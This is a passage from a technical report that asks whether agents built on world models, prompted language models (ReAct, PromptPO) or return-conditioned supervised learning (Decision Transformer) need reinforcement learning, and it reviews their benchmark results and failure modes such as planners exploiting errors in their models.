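The team tested the system on Franka arms in two labs, neither of which appears in the Droid recordings, with a single uncalibrated camera and no further training. They compared it with Octo, a model trained to copy recorded actions. Octo had learned from more than a million recorded attempts, and the team then trained it further on the whole of Droid. Each lab ran ten trials of each task, and these are the averages:

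| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

Placing a box requires grasping it, yet the success rate for placing is much higher than for grasping alone. The rates probably depend a lot on how the team set up each task, and ten trials per lab is a small sample.

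The second baseline was Cosmos, a video-generation model from Nvidia. The team trained it further on Droid and planned with it by the same cross-entropy method. Cosmos took four minutes to compute one action with 80 candidates per round, while V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds with 800. Each attempt to place an object takes 18 actions, which means about five minutes of planning with V-JEPA 2-AC and over an hour with Cosmos. Cosmos reached positions in 80% of trials. It grasped the box in 20%, the same rate as V-JEPA 2-AC in that lab, but never grasped the cup or placed either object.

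These trials refute the task-training claim for simple object handling. They don't directly test the capability claim, because neither baseline was trained with reinforcement learning.

The system was also sensitive to the camera's position. It has to infer from the image which way a movement command will send the gripper, often without seeing the robot's base. The team tried camera positions by hand until one worked well, then used it for all experiments. They later measured the problem and found that the direction of the inferred movements rotated almost in proportion to the camera's angle around the table. They suggest correcting for this by having the arm make random movements first and computing the rotation from the results, but they did not do this in the trials.

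### Planning further ahead

Two things limit how far ahead V-JEPA 2-AC can plan. Errors accumulate when the predictor works from its own predictions, and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length. With ten options at each step, there are a hundred two-step sequences and ten billion ten-step sequences. Yet some tasks require planning further ahead because the arm has to move away from the goal before it can reach it, just as choosing "long" in the small example means giving up an immediate reward.

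*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), from a group that includes FAIR researchers, addresses this with two world models trained on about 130 hours of robot recordings. The coarse model takes a sequence of movements, compressed into a learned code of four numbers, and predicts the result. The planner first searches over these codes for a route to the goal image. It then takes the first state on that route as a subgoal and uses the fine-grained model to search for movements that lead there. Both searches use the cross-entropy method, and the planner repeats them after every step.

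With only the final goal image, this system placed a cup in 70% of trials and a box in 60%, with fifty trials per task. The one-level V-JEPA 2-AC planner never succeeded at either. These results confirm that the original planner relied on the intermediate images and show that a planner can produce its own subgoals without training on reward.

The same researchers compared planners with reinforcement learning in simulation. In the Push-T task, a system must push a T-shaped block into a given position. The reinforcement learning figures below are for HIQL, which performed best of three such methods at every distance.

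| Steps from start to goal | One-level planner | Two-level planner | Best reinforcement learning method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 84% | 89% | 55% |
| 50 | 55% | 78% | 30% |
| 75 | 17% | 61% | 20% |

The two-level planner also did better on the largest distances in unfamiliar mazes, by 83% to 48%. These results count against the capability claim for tasks of this size. But the reinforcement learning methods here learn from recorded data and can't explore, and exploration is one of the main reasons to use reinforcement learning.

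Several more systems appeared in October 2026. *RoboJEPA* (2026) keeps the frozen encoder and trains the predictor on a much larger mixture of robot recordings. *Slot-JEPA* (2026), which represents a scene as separate objects, reports 86.1% success at planning for a robot arm in the REALM manipulation environment, against 35.2% for V-JEPA 2.1. Replacing only V-JEPA 2.1's predictor raised its score to 58.3%, so much of the gap came from the quality of the predictions. *H-JEPA* (2026) trains a hierarchy of world models together, but does not yet test whether the gains carry over to a physical robot that replans as it moves.

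### How planners exploit errors in their models

A planner picks the action with the highest estimated return, so it favors actions whose returns its model overestimates. The ten gambles in the forty-episode log happened to give the correct average of 1. If the log had contained only two gambles, there would have been an 18% chance (2 × 0.1 × 0.9) that exactly one of them won. In that case the model would estimate the gamble's return at 5, and a search would choose it over "steady", which is worth 4. The gamble would still return only 1 on average.

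The model's estimate is unbiased in this case. Two gambles both lose 81% of the time, which gives an estimate of 0. One of them wins 18% of the time, which gives 5, and both win 1% of the time, which gives 10. The average estimate is 0.18 × 5 + 0.01 × 10 = 1, the true value. But underestimates don't affect the planner's choice, because it picks "steady" anyway, while overestimates make it gamble. Averaged over all such logs, the planner predicts a return of 4.24 for its chosen plan and actually gets 3.43.

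A wider search makes this worse. If M offered twenty different gambles, all as bad as the first, and the log contained two tries of each, the chance that at least one of them had won would be about 98.5%, so the planner would almost always gamble. It would do so in every episode, because replanning with the same model repeats the mistake. More data would correct this. For a gamble with one win in two tries, one more loss would lower the estimate to 3.3, and "steady" would again have the higher estimate.

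In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured the same effect in a simulated maze, using a trained H-JEPA world model. The planner starts from random plans and adjusts them step by step to lower the predicted distance to a goal. They executed each plan in the simulator and compared the real result with the prediction. The real error fell from 25.3 to 23.0 over the first ten adjustments. It was 22.8 after thirty and 23.4 after ninety, so the last sixty adjustments made the plans slightly worse. The predicted error kept falling throughout, and the gap between prediction and reality nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7.

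Their explanation is that the predicted error equals the real error minus the model's optimism. A change to the plan can therefore lower the predicted error either by reducing the real error or by increasing the model's optimism, and the search cannot distinguish between the two.

An error that affects every plan equally doesn't change which plan is selected. A model that overrated every payoff in the small example by 3 would still select "steady". Liu and colleagues tested whether their model could at least rank plans correctly. At each of 300 points in the maze, they executed eight plans from each of several sources and checked how often the model had picked the best one. With action sequences taken from the training recordings, it did so 27% of the time, roughly twice the 12.5% expected by chance. With plans produced by the long search, it did so 12% of the time. The model was still fairly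 good at comparing ordinary plans, but the search had found plans that it could rank no better than chance.

Their solution is to search less. They train a separate network on the recordings to reproduce the actions that led from one state to another. This network generates a hundred plans, and they use the world model only to choose among them. The real error was then 20.2, lower than after any number of adjustments they tested. Assran and colleagues had taken a similar precaution by capping each movement of the real arm at about 13 cm, because larger movements were rare in their model's training data.

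Here, a search optimizes against an imperfect prediction, so it exploits a flawed score even though training used no reward. People often discuss such exploitation as a hazard of reinforcement learning.

### Simulators written as code

A world model can also be an ordinary program. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) had Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro write simulators of games. Gemini receives the rules in plain English and records of five games played with random moves, then writes Python functions that list the legal moves, update the position after a move, detect the end of the game and give the payoffs. Unlike a policy written as code, the simulator does not specify which move to choose.

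The first version often contains mistakes, so the system turns every recorded move into an automatic test. If the simulator predicts the wrong position or payoff, the system sends Gemini the error message and asks for a correction. This continues until the simulator passes every test or the system reaches its limit on requests.

Monte Carlo tree search then chooses the moves. It simulates a thousand continuations of the current position, trying moves more often if they have done well so far. To evaluate a new position, it either plays ten random games from there or uses a scoring function that Gemini also wrote. In games with hidden cards, another function written by Gemini estimates what those cards might be from what the player has observed.

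Lehrach and colleagues tested this on ten games, four of which they invented so that Gemini could not have seen them in training. In five games the players see everything: noughts and crosses, Connect Four, backgammon, and new variants of noughts and crosses and of chess. The other five have hidden information: Leduc poker (a simplified poker), a bargaining game, gin rummy, and two new games called Quadranto and Hand of War. The opponents were a random player, Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing moves directly, and the same tree search running on the games' true code. Each result is an average over a hundred matches.

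In the five games without hidden information, the system beat Gemini every time and played about as well as the search that had the true code. It also beat or matched Gemini in all of the other five games except Hand of War.

A simulator's accuracy did not always predict how well the system played. The simulator for Hand of War predicted about 98% of test moves correctly, but the system still lost to Gemini. The code-writing step failed on gin rummy, which has complicated scoring. Even after 500 requests, the simulator got fewer than 80% of test moves right, but the system won because Gemini played very weakly and often forfeited.

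*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) studies this problem and concludes that a simulator can predict random games accurately and still be inadequate for playing well. The small example suggests one reason. An episode of random play has a one in four chance of ending with "steady", so 24% of five-episode logs never include it. A simulator with the wrong payoff for "steady" would then pass every test, even though the best policy depends on that payoff. Random games rarely reach the positions that matter to strong players, but a search for strong moves goes straight to them.

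The chess variant is relevant to the online challenge to build a superhuman player for newly invented rules. A program given the rules played reasonably well with no reinforcement learning update on the game. It beat Gemini and was competitive with an equally limited search, but that is far from superhuman play, so the challenge as stated remains open.

This system is a weaker counterexample to the history claim than V-JEPA 2-AC. Google trains its "thinking" models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, partly by reinforcement learning, which may have improved Gemini's ability to write and correct code. However, the finished simulator is a text file that a human programmer could have written, and tree search would play identically whoever wrote it. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) moves the code-writing to smaller language models. Once the program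 is correct, tree search can use it without further training.

### The dispute over "model-based reinforcement learning"

Earlier systems also planned with learned models, including PETS, which Kurtland Chua and colleagues published in 2018, and PlaNet, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues published in 2019. PETS trained several neural networks to predict the next state, so that disagreement between them would indicate where the predictions were unreliable. PlaNet learned from camera images and also learned to predict rewards. Both systems chose actions with the cross-entropy method, replanned at every step, and did not train a policy.

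The researchers nevertheless called this work model-based reinforcement learning, understandably, because the tasks came with numerical rewards, the systems learned by trial and error, and the natural competitors were "model-free" methods, such as Q-learning and policy gradients, on the same tasks. Each system acted, added the results to its data and retrained its model. This also corrects the model when it overrates a risky action, since trying the action produces evidence against the prediction. The label described the problem and how the systems gathered data, and it didn't imply that rewards had adjusted a policy.

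V-JEPA 2-AC chooses actions much as PETS did, but it learned from fixed recordings without rewards. Papers on such systems use the label "reinforcement learning" inconsistently. *RoboJEPA* classifies PETS as "model-based control". *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* calls learning to predict an environment a core idea of model-based reinforcement learning, but presents reinforcement learning methods as competing approaches.

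The disagreement is sharper among writers on AI safety. Some regard model-based methods as a central part of reinforcement learning. At least one would exclude them, because learning that a system fits a definition wide enough to include them reveals almost nothing about it. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, is a common example in these arguments, but it also trains its networks on the results of its own search, so it doesn't settle the question for systems that only plan. The exploration criterion more clearly separates PETS and PlaNet, which count as reinforcement learning because they had to try actions to find out how good they were, from V-JEPA 2-AC, which does not.

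The cross-entropy method adjusts the center and width of its bell curves according to scores, so it could be considered a small reinforcement learning algorithm itself. But those scores are predictions about actions that the robot has mostly never taken, and the adjustments last only until the next action. Training a policy inside the world model would produce lasting changes instead. Assran and colleagues suggest this as a way to speed up planning, and Lehrach and colleagues tried it in their simulators with a policy gradient algorithm called PPO. A policy trained that way has received reinforcement learning updates, even if every reward came from a simulation, and it retains what it learned when the simulator is no longer available.

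## Language models that act from a prompt: ReAct and PromptPO

V-JEPA 2-AC could put a cup in a new place only after people had broken the task into intermediate images. A language model can write the intermediate steps itself, because it has learned from text in which people explain how to do things. A prompted agent relies on this ability. It is a language model with fixed parameters that repeatedly receives observations and issues actions.

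ReAct (2022) mainly used a base model, a language model trained only to predict text, so it is evidence about the history claim. PromptPO (2026) competes with reinforcement learning algorithms on problems used to test those algorithms, but its language model had already been trained with reinforcement learning.

### The ReAct loop

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, connected PaLM-540B, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters, to environments that accept commands and return results as text. Before each action, the model receives everything that has happened so far, called the context:

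c_t = (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, o_t)

Here each o is an observation and each a is an action. The model continues this text, and a program runs the continuation as a command and adds the result to the context. The loop is therefore a policy in the ordinary sense. Its behavior changes as the context grows, even though the model's parameters stay fixed.

ReAct also lets the model write a "thought" instead of a command. Formally, the set of actions A becomes A ∪ L, where L is the set of all possible texts. The model adds the thought to its context, where it influences later commands, but the thought doesn't change the environment or return any information from it.

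The prompt opens with one or two worked examples, in which a person solved a similar task and typed their thoughts alongside their actions, followed by the new task. A model trained to continue text tends to continue the pattern, so it produces its own thoughts and actions.

### A household task

ALFWorld is a text game set in a simulated house. In one game, the player stands in a kitchen with 25 numbered locations and has to put a clean knife on a countertop. PaLM-540B went about it as follows:

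1. It wrote a plan, which was to find a knife, clean it at the sink and put it on a countertop. It then listed the places where a knife was likely to be.
2. It went to all six cabinets and all three drawers. Six of the nine were closed, and it didn't open any of them.
3. It found a knife on the second countertop it checked, noted in a thought that it should take the knife, and took it.
4. After another thought, it went to the sink and cleaned the knife.
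5. It went back to the first countertop and put the knife there.

The run took sixteen commands and five thoughts. It fits this report's definition of agency, and one sentence in the prompt specified the outcome. The search was careless, though, and would have missed a knife in a drawer.

Yao and colleagues ran the same game with the thoughts removed from the worked examples. The model found the knife sooner but tried to clean it before walking to the sink. The game returned a message that nothing had happened, and the model kept repeating the same few commands. A written reminder to go to the sink next would probably have prevented this. In another game, a person made a failing run succeed by deleting one false sentence from a thought and adding hints to a later one.

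Someone could use the same loop on the small example by pasting its table into the prompt. The model could then do the backward calculation in a thought, and redo it in a new thought if a payoff changed. Without the table, the model would have only the names of the actions. Its knowledge of English might lead it to choose "steady" over "gamble", but nothing about the word "long" suggests a higher payoff than "short". ALFWorld suits language models because its kitchens resemble real ones, so knowing where people keep knives gives a model much of the guidance that the table provides here.

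### Results against trained baselines

For each of ALFWorld's six types of task, Yao and colleagues wrote three worked examples and made six prompts by pairing them in different orders. They tested the prompts on 134 new games and compared the results with those of BUTLER, a system trained to imitate about 100,000 expert solutions for each type of task.

They also tested ReAct on WebShop, a simulated online store with 1.18 million real products, where the task is to buy an item that matches a written request. One baseline had learned by imitation from 1,012 recorded human shopping sessions. A second received the same training, followed by reinforcement learning on 10,587 shopping requests. ReAct had one worked example in its prompt.

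| System | ALFWorld tasks completed | WebShop purchases meeting every requirement |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 71% | 40.0% |
| Same model without thoughts | 45% | 30.1% |
| Imitation | 37% | 29.1% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | not tested | 28.7% |
| Human experts | not reported | 59.6% |

The ALFWorld figures are for the best of several prompts or training runs. ReAct averaged 57% over its six prompts, and its worst prompt reached 48%, still above BUTLER's best run. Yao and colleagues mention that a fine-tuned GPT-2, a much older language model, did far better than BUTLER, but they left it out of the comparison because it was trained on all the task types together.

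The paper's abstract claims that ReAct beat "imitation and reinforcement learning methods" on the two benchmarks, but only the WebShop comparison involves reinforcement learning. There, adding reinforcement learning raised the average share of requested features that the purchased product had from 59.9% to 62.4%, compared with 66.6% for ReAct. It did not raise the rate of complete success.

These results refute the task-training claim for short household and shopping tasks. They are much weaker evidence about the capability claim, because they compare a very large model trained on a broad sample of human writing with baselines trained narrowly for one task. A fairer test would train PaLM-540B on WebShop with reinforcement learning and measure the improvement.

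*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the explanation for ReAct's success. It reports that performance on tasks such as ALFWorld depends mainly on how closely the worked examples resemble the new task, and that trivial changes to the examples, such as using synonyms, can lower performance. Neither mixing thoughts with actions nor the content of the thoughts explained the results.

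The knife game gives some support to this criticism. One worked example for the same type of task, putting a clean lettuce on a dining table, opens with a thought that states the plan. PaLM-540B's opening thought is the same sentence with the object and the destination changed. The model did adapt the list of likely places and search a kitchen with a different layout, but the step of cleaning the object between finding and placing it came from the example. If the criticism is right, ReAct mostly adapts a demonstrated procedure, and its success doesn't show that the model could plan an unfamiliar task. It would then be a less impressive agent, but that wouldn't mean it had been trained with reinforcement learning.

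### PaLM's training history

ReAct is a counterexample to the history claim only if PaLM-540B was a base model. *Transformer models* (2023), a catalogue, lists PaLM's training task as language modelling on 780 billion tokens of web pages, books, Wikipedia, news articles, source code and social media conversations. Google later trained a version to follow instructions, using about 1,800 tasks. *Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, lists that version separately as Flan-PaLM-540B.

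Yao and colleagues used the original PaLM with its parameters frozen. They also ran ReAct on a version of GPT-3, which completed 78% of the ALFWorld games, compared with 71% for PaLM. They suggest that GPT-3 may have done better because OpenAI had fine-tuned it to follow human instructions, an explanation that makes sense only if PaLM had no such training. On this evidence, nobody had updated PaLM-540B's parameters from rewards, on these tasks or any others.

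The claim about the model's history also covers whatever produced its training text. A large collection of web pages from before 2022 probably includes some output from artificial systems that learned from reward, such as published games by Go and chess programs. Those games are unlikely to have helped the model with a task like finding a knife in a kitchen. The problem would be more serious for a base model trained today, because the web now contains a great deal of text from chatbots trained partly by reinforcement learning. The age of the ReAct result is therefore an advantage, since later agents are far more capable but rarely have a history as free of reinforcement learning.

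### The objection from human-written data

A defender of the history claim can reply that people wrote PaLM's training text, and that people learn from reward. On this view, reinforcement learning in human brains produced the abilities that ReAct displays, and the model acquired them from what people wrote.

Anyone who gives this reply is relying on a version of the claim that no counterexample could refute. They also accept that predicting text is enough to transfer those abilities to a machine. If so, a developer who avoids reinforcement learning algorithms and never computes a reward can still end up with an agent. In the debates on AI alignment, one participant similarly argued that turning a capable base model into an agent takes little more than a prompt telling it to make a plan and carry it out. ReAct supports this on a small scale.

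The reply also assumes that people learn mainly from reward. People learn a good deal by watching others and being told, and someone who writes that dirty knives go in the sink may never have been rewarded for discovering it. Even Sutton doesn't think most learning comes from reward. If human abilities have mixed origins, the existence of human text doesn't show that its useful parts came from reinforcement learning.

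However, the objection suggests a testable prediction. If a language model's skill at acting comes from what people have written down, the model should do well on tasks people can describe in words and badly on tasks they perform without being able to say how. PromptPO's results largely fit this prediction.

### How PromptPO works

Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill (2026), in *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?*, asked whether a language model could replace standard reinforcement learning algorithms. Their title uses "RL" for the problem, and their question is whether the usual methods are needed to solve it. The method, Prompted Policy Optimization or PromptPO, uses Google's Gemini 3 Pro and works as follows:

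1. Gemini receives Python code that describes the states, the actions and the reward function. It does not receive the transition probabilities, so it isn't told what its actions will lead to.
2. It writes a function that summarizes an episode with a few statistics, such as the highest and lowest values of quantities related to the reward.
3. It writes ten candidate policies, each of them a Python program that takes an observation and returns an action.
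4. An ordinary program runs every candidate in the environment and adds up the rewards.
5. Gemini sees the returns and statistics of the best candidate and writes a few sentences comparing it with earlier ones.
6. It then writes ten new candidates, with the best programs from previous rounds and its comments on them in the prompt.

Because the programs choose the individual actions, rather than the language model as in ReAct, long episodes are practical. One test problem, a simulation of insulin treatment, requires a decision every five minutes for twenty days, or 5,760 decisions per episode.

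Brooks, Walls and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Can Implement Policy Iteration*, had already used trial and error to improve a language model's behavior without changing its parameters. Their method used no expert demonstrations and repeatedly updated the prompt from which Codex, a language model for code, derived its policy. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill have the language model write programs because, they argue, asking it for every action does not scale naturally to long episodes.

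In the small example, the reward code would show Gemini the payoffs, but not that "long" leads to M. Q-learning would have to discover both. If some of the ten candidates start with "short" and others with "long" followed by "steady", running each once gives returns of 1 and 4 respectively, so the first round is enough to find the right program.

Picking the program with the highest score can favor one that gambled and got lucky, as happened with the planner whose log was too short. If three of the ten candidates gambled in M and each ran once, the chance that at least one of them won 10 and beat "steady" would be 27%. Averaging each candidate's return over five episodes would reduce this chance to about 2.5%, because a gambling program would then need at least three wins in five to beat "steady".

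### Nineteen environments

Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill ran several widely used reinforcement learning algorithms, including PPO and SAC, and compared PromptPO with the best one in each environment. PromptPO did at least as well in 15 of 19 environments. It needed substantially less interaction with the environment in 14, and less than a tenth as much in 11. Each result is an average over three runs. The typical reductions in interaction given below come mostly from the blog version of their paper, *When are LLM's sufficient policy optimizers for sequential RL tasks?* (2026).

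| Environments | Number | PromptPO against the best algorithm | Reduction in interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoiseWorld, random grid worlds | 5 | Equal in all five | More than 10 times on average |
| Point Maze, steering a ball through a maze | 1 | Equal | 7 times |
| Meta-World, a simulated robot arm | 4 | Equal in three, better in one | More than 7 times in the three it equalled |
| Simulated insulin, pandemic and traffic control | 3 | Equal in one, better in two | More than 60 times for the pandemic |
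| MuJoCo, simulated bodies and joints | 6 | At least equal in two, worse in four | Large in one task, none in another |

The 15 successes include two NoiseWorld grids that neither side came close to solving, so "matched" sometimes means that both failed.

The MuJoCo failures were Hopper, Ant, Half-Cheetah and Inverted Pendulum. In these tasks, the policy has to set forces directly, such as the torque on each joint of a running figure. In Meta-World, it specifies where the gripper should move, and the simulator controls the joints. Gemini wrote proportional controllers for both sets of tasks, which push harder the further something is from its target. That works well for moving a gripper to a button, but a running gait has no such obvious target for each joint at each moment, and people rarely describe running in terms of torques.

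So the failures fit the idea that the model draws on knowledge people have put into words. Another explanation is that small adjustments to a neural network can produce movements that a short program with a few constants can't express. The results don't distinguish between these explanations. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill suggest redefining the actions to make such tasks easier for PromptPO. They expect it to struggle also when the reward function is a neural network, because the model couldn't read what earns reward.

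Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill acknowledge that PromptPO benefits from Gemini's earlier training. Most of the environments are public, and descriptions of them are probably in the training data. Gemini reproduced the standard Point Maze map from memory, without internet access, so they drew a new one. The reinforcement learning algorithms started from random policies. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill say this asymmetry is intentional, because they wanted to know how far earlier training can replace interaction, and because someone with a practical problem can use either method. But the savings are only in steps in the test environment and exclude everything it took to train Gemini, so they don't show that language models learn to act from less experience overall.

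### Value iteration on the grid worlds

NoiseWorld was the main attempt to test PromptPO on something Gemini could not have memorized. Each board is a 10 × 10 grid with the start in one corner and the goal in the opposite corner. Each step subtracts 1 point, and reaching the goal adds 1,000. Some cells are walls, some may hold the player in place, some may send it back to the start, and some end the episode with a penalty of 1,000. The model receives a number for each cell's type but no explanation of what the numbers mean.

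The programs it wrote for these boards estimated the transition probabilities from experience and then planned with them at every step. Some used Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths. Others used value iteration, which extends the backward calculation to problems where the player can return to an earlier state. It repeats the following update for every state until the values stop changing:

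V(s) ← max over a of [ R(s, a) + Σ p̂(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) ]

Here p̂ is the estimated chance of arriving in state s′. Suppose three out of four attempts to leave a certain type of cell have succeeded, so p̂ is 0.75. Leaving it takes 1/0.75 = 1.33 steps on average, a third of a step more than leaving an ordinary cell. If a detour takes two extra steps, the program should go straight through. If only one attempt in four had succeeded, leaving would take four steps on average, three more than usual, and the detour would be better.

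Gemini used value iteration without being asked to. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill suggest that it relied on knowledge of good optimization methods, not knowledge of the environment, to handle the unfamiliar boards. Although a language model wrote it, the resulting agent belongs with the planners that use learned world models.

On these boards, the best program also appeared in the first round, before Gemini revised any program in response to feedback. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill attribute this to the variety of the ten candidates, which worked as a form of exploration. This variety was not enough on the two boards where the goal gives a reward only if the player first visits two special cells in the right order. None of the candidates found that sequence, and neither did the reinforcement learning algorithms. When the experimenters described the requirement in the prompt for one of these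 boards, PromptPO produced a nearly optimal policy.

### No reinforcement learning on this task, or none in the history

PromptPO solves these tasks without changing Gemini's parameters, but whether it avoids reinforcement learning updates altogether depends on what counts as the system. A proportional controller has a few constants that set how hard it pushes, and Gemini changes these policy parameters in response to the returns from the controller's actions. One could reasonably call this a reinforcement learning update with a language model in place of the update formula. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill compare PromptPO with REINFORCE, an early policy gradient method, because both learn from the returns of whole episodes.

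The NoiseWorld programs are a clearer case, because rewards only determined which of ten finished programs to keep, and the programs then chose their actions by planning. ReAct is clearer still, because the worked examples in its prompt stayed the same whatever happened in earlier games, and its loop used no rewards.

The comparison is much more one-sided for training history. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists reinforcement learning data and human-preference data among the material used after initial training. Google trained the model with reinforcement learning techniques that can draw on multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving data. The card also lists reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback as a safety measure. PromptPO is therefore not a counterexample to the claim about training history, even if we exclude human brains from that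 history.

The card doesn't specify which abilities came from which stage of training. Value iteration appears in many textbooks and code repositories, so a base model could have learned to write it by predicting text. But choosing it without a hint, fitting it to an unfamiliar board and getting the code to run are the kind of multi-step problem-solving that Google's later training rewarded. The card also doesn't list the individual tasks, so this training could have included problems resembling the public environments. That is less of a concern for NoiseWorld because its boards are random.

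An experiment could separate these possibilities by running PromptPO on newly generated boards, using the same model before and after its reinforcement learning. If the base model wrote equally good planners, PromptPO would be a much stronger counterexample than ReAct, because it would match reinforcement learning algorithms on their own problems without using a model trained on reward. If the base model failed, that would favor the capability claim, but only once tests had shown that supervised training on good programs could not bring it to the same level.

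## Supervised learning from logged decisions: the Decision Transformer and chess without search

ReAct's language model learned from all kinds of text. A developer can also train a network on a log of decisions, which records the situations a person or system faced and the actions they took. A network that only copies the log will repeat its mistakes as well as its successes. A network that copied the forty-episode log from the small example would choose at random, as the logged system did, and earn 1.75 on average. To get a better policy from supervised learning, the developer needs a log that records more than situations and actions. The Decision Transformer uses the return that followed each action, and a chess network from Google DeepMind uses a chess engine's rating of every legal move.

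### Predicting actions from returns

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, worked on offline reinforcement learning, the field's name for finding a good policy from a fixed log with no chance to try anything new. "Reinforcement learning" in that name refers to the problem. Their method writes each episode as one sequence:

(R̂₁, s₁, a₁, R̂₂, s₂, a₂, …)

Here s is a state, a is an action, and R̂ is the return-to-go, the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the episode. A transformer reads the most recent steps, usually 20 to 50, and learns to predict each recorded action from what came before it. It is trained with an ordinary supervised learning loss, which is large when the prediction is far from the recorded action. Jürgen Schmidhuber and Aviral Kumar had separately proposed learning actions from desired returns in 2019. Chen and colleagues treated the whole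 episode as a sequence, much as a language model treats a text.

At run time, a person puts the desired return at the start of the sequence. The model predicts the action that goes with that return, and a program executes it. The program then subtracts the reward from the request, and the model predicts the next action. After training on the forty episodes, the model would have examples for four different requests:

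| Requested return | Choice in S | Choice in M | Average return earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | long | gamble | 1 |
| 4 | long | steady | 4 |
| 1 | short | none | 1 |
| 0 | long | gamble | 1 |

A request for 4 produces the best policy. As with V-JEPA 2-AC's goal image, a person supplies the objective at run time.

This report counts the Decision Transformer's training as supervised learning because the return is only an input and the target is always the recorded action. A policy gradient makes the action "long" more likely after a good return and less likely after a bad one. The Decision Transformer learns from a losing gamble in the same way as from a winning one, since both are correct examples of how to get a particular return. Rewards do affect this training, however, so a definition of reinforcement learning that covered every parameter change that depends on rewards would include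 it.

The method also weakens Butlin's argument that supervised learning is insensitive to the instrumental value of outputs. Given a request for 4, the model chooses "long" because the log pairs that choice with a later reward.

### Atari games and simulated bodies

For the Atari games, Chen and colleagues trained on 500,000 steps, 1% of what an agent using DQN, a version of Q-learning with a neural network, had observed during its own training. They also used nine datasets from the D4RL benchmark, in which simulated bodies run, hop or walk. The main competitor was conservative Q-learning (CQL), which learns from a fixed log and keeps its value estimates low to avoid overrating actions that the log rarely contains.

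| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | Plain imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 211.1 | 138.9 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 104.2 | 17.3 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 111.9 | 85.2 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Average of nine D4RL datasets | 74.7 | 63.9 | 47.7 |

A score of 100 means a professional player's level on Atari and an expert policy's level on D4RL. (The paper lists 46.4 for imitation in the last row, but that average includes three more datasets.) The Atari results vary a lot between training runs. The standard deviation for Breakout was 97.5 over three runs, so the lead over CQL there is uncertain.

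The Decision Transformer had a clearer advantage when rewards came late. Chen and colleagues changed three of the D4RL datasets so that the whole return arrived at the last step. CQL's scores fell to between 2 and 9, while the Decision Transformer lost at most about 7 points.

The transformer may matter less than the name suggests. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that the small network from *RvS* (2021), which is given only the current state and the desired return, matches the Decision Transformer on most of the D4RL running and walking tasks. But on Atari, Chen and colleagues found that the Decision Transformer did much worse when given only the latest step.

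These benchmarks are poor evidence against the history claim, because much of the data came from systems that had learned from rewards. The Key-to-Door experiment avoids this problem by training only on random play. A player passes through three rooms and gets a reward at the door in the last room only if it picked up a key in the first. Random play succeeds 3.1% of the time. After training on 10,000 random episodes, the Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time and CQL 13.3%. Copying only the successful episodes worked about as well, at 95.1%. Q-learning methods such as CQL have to pass the value of the reward back through the episode step by step, whereas the return-to-go includes the reward from the first step.

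Key-to-Door is a small task, but no part of the model's training history involved learning from reward. It is therefore a counterexample to both the task-training claim and the history claim, if training on returns as inputs doesn't count as a reinforcement learning update.

### Requests for a lucky return

On Atari, Chen and colleagues requested either roughly the highest return in the data or about five times as much. Someone who didn't already know the answer to the small example would probably also request the highest return in its log, which is 10. The only episode that returned 10 contains a winning gamble, so the model gambles and earns 1 on average, less than the random system that produced the log.

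Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, give a formula for the policy that this kind of training approaches with unlimited data:

π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

Here g is the requested return and β is the policy that produced the log. The fraction is how often that return follows the action in that state, divided by how often it follows the state overall. For "gamble" in M and a requested return of 10, the result is 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.05 = 1, so the model always gambles. The probability of winning cancels out, so a model with enough data would still gamble every time even if the gamble won only once in a million tries.

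The Decision Transformer chooses the gamble even though the frequencies in its log are exactly right, whereas the planner with a learned world model overrated the gamble only when its log was too short.

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) proves a general version of this result. With unlimited data, a system of this type reliably achieves a requested outcome only if the environment behaves the same way in the episodes with that outcome as it does in general. A request for 4 meets this condition because "steady" always returns 4. A request for 10 does not, because the gamble won in every episode that returned 10 but wins only one time in ten overall.

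Paster and colleagues tested the Decision Transformer on a gambling game in which one of three actions always gives a reward of 1. It averaged about 0, while CQL averaged the full 1. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, where the maximum is also 1, the Decision Transformer scored 0.57 and CQL 0.70. Using all 5 million recorded steps instead of 5% of them did not help. They point out that the usual benchmarks don't reveal this weakness because they involve little or no chance.

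Their solution, ESPER, sorts episodes into groups such that knowing an episode's group gives no information about its luck, then replaces each episode's return with its group's average. In the small example, the ten gambling episodes would form one group with an average of 1, which leaves 4 as the highest return to request. ESPER scored 1.0 in the gambling game and 0.81 in 2048. However, a group average is an estimate of expected return, so ESPER brings back much of the value estimation that the Decision Transformer was meant to avoid. It also has to learn a model of how the environment responds.

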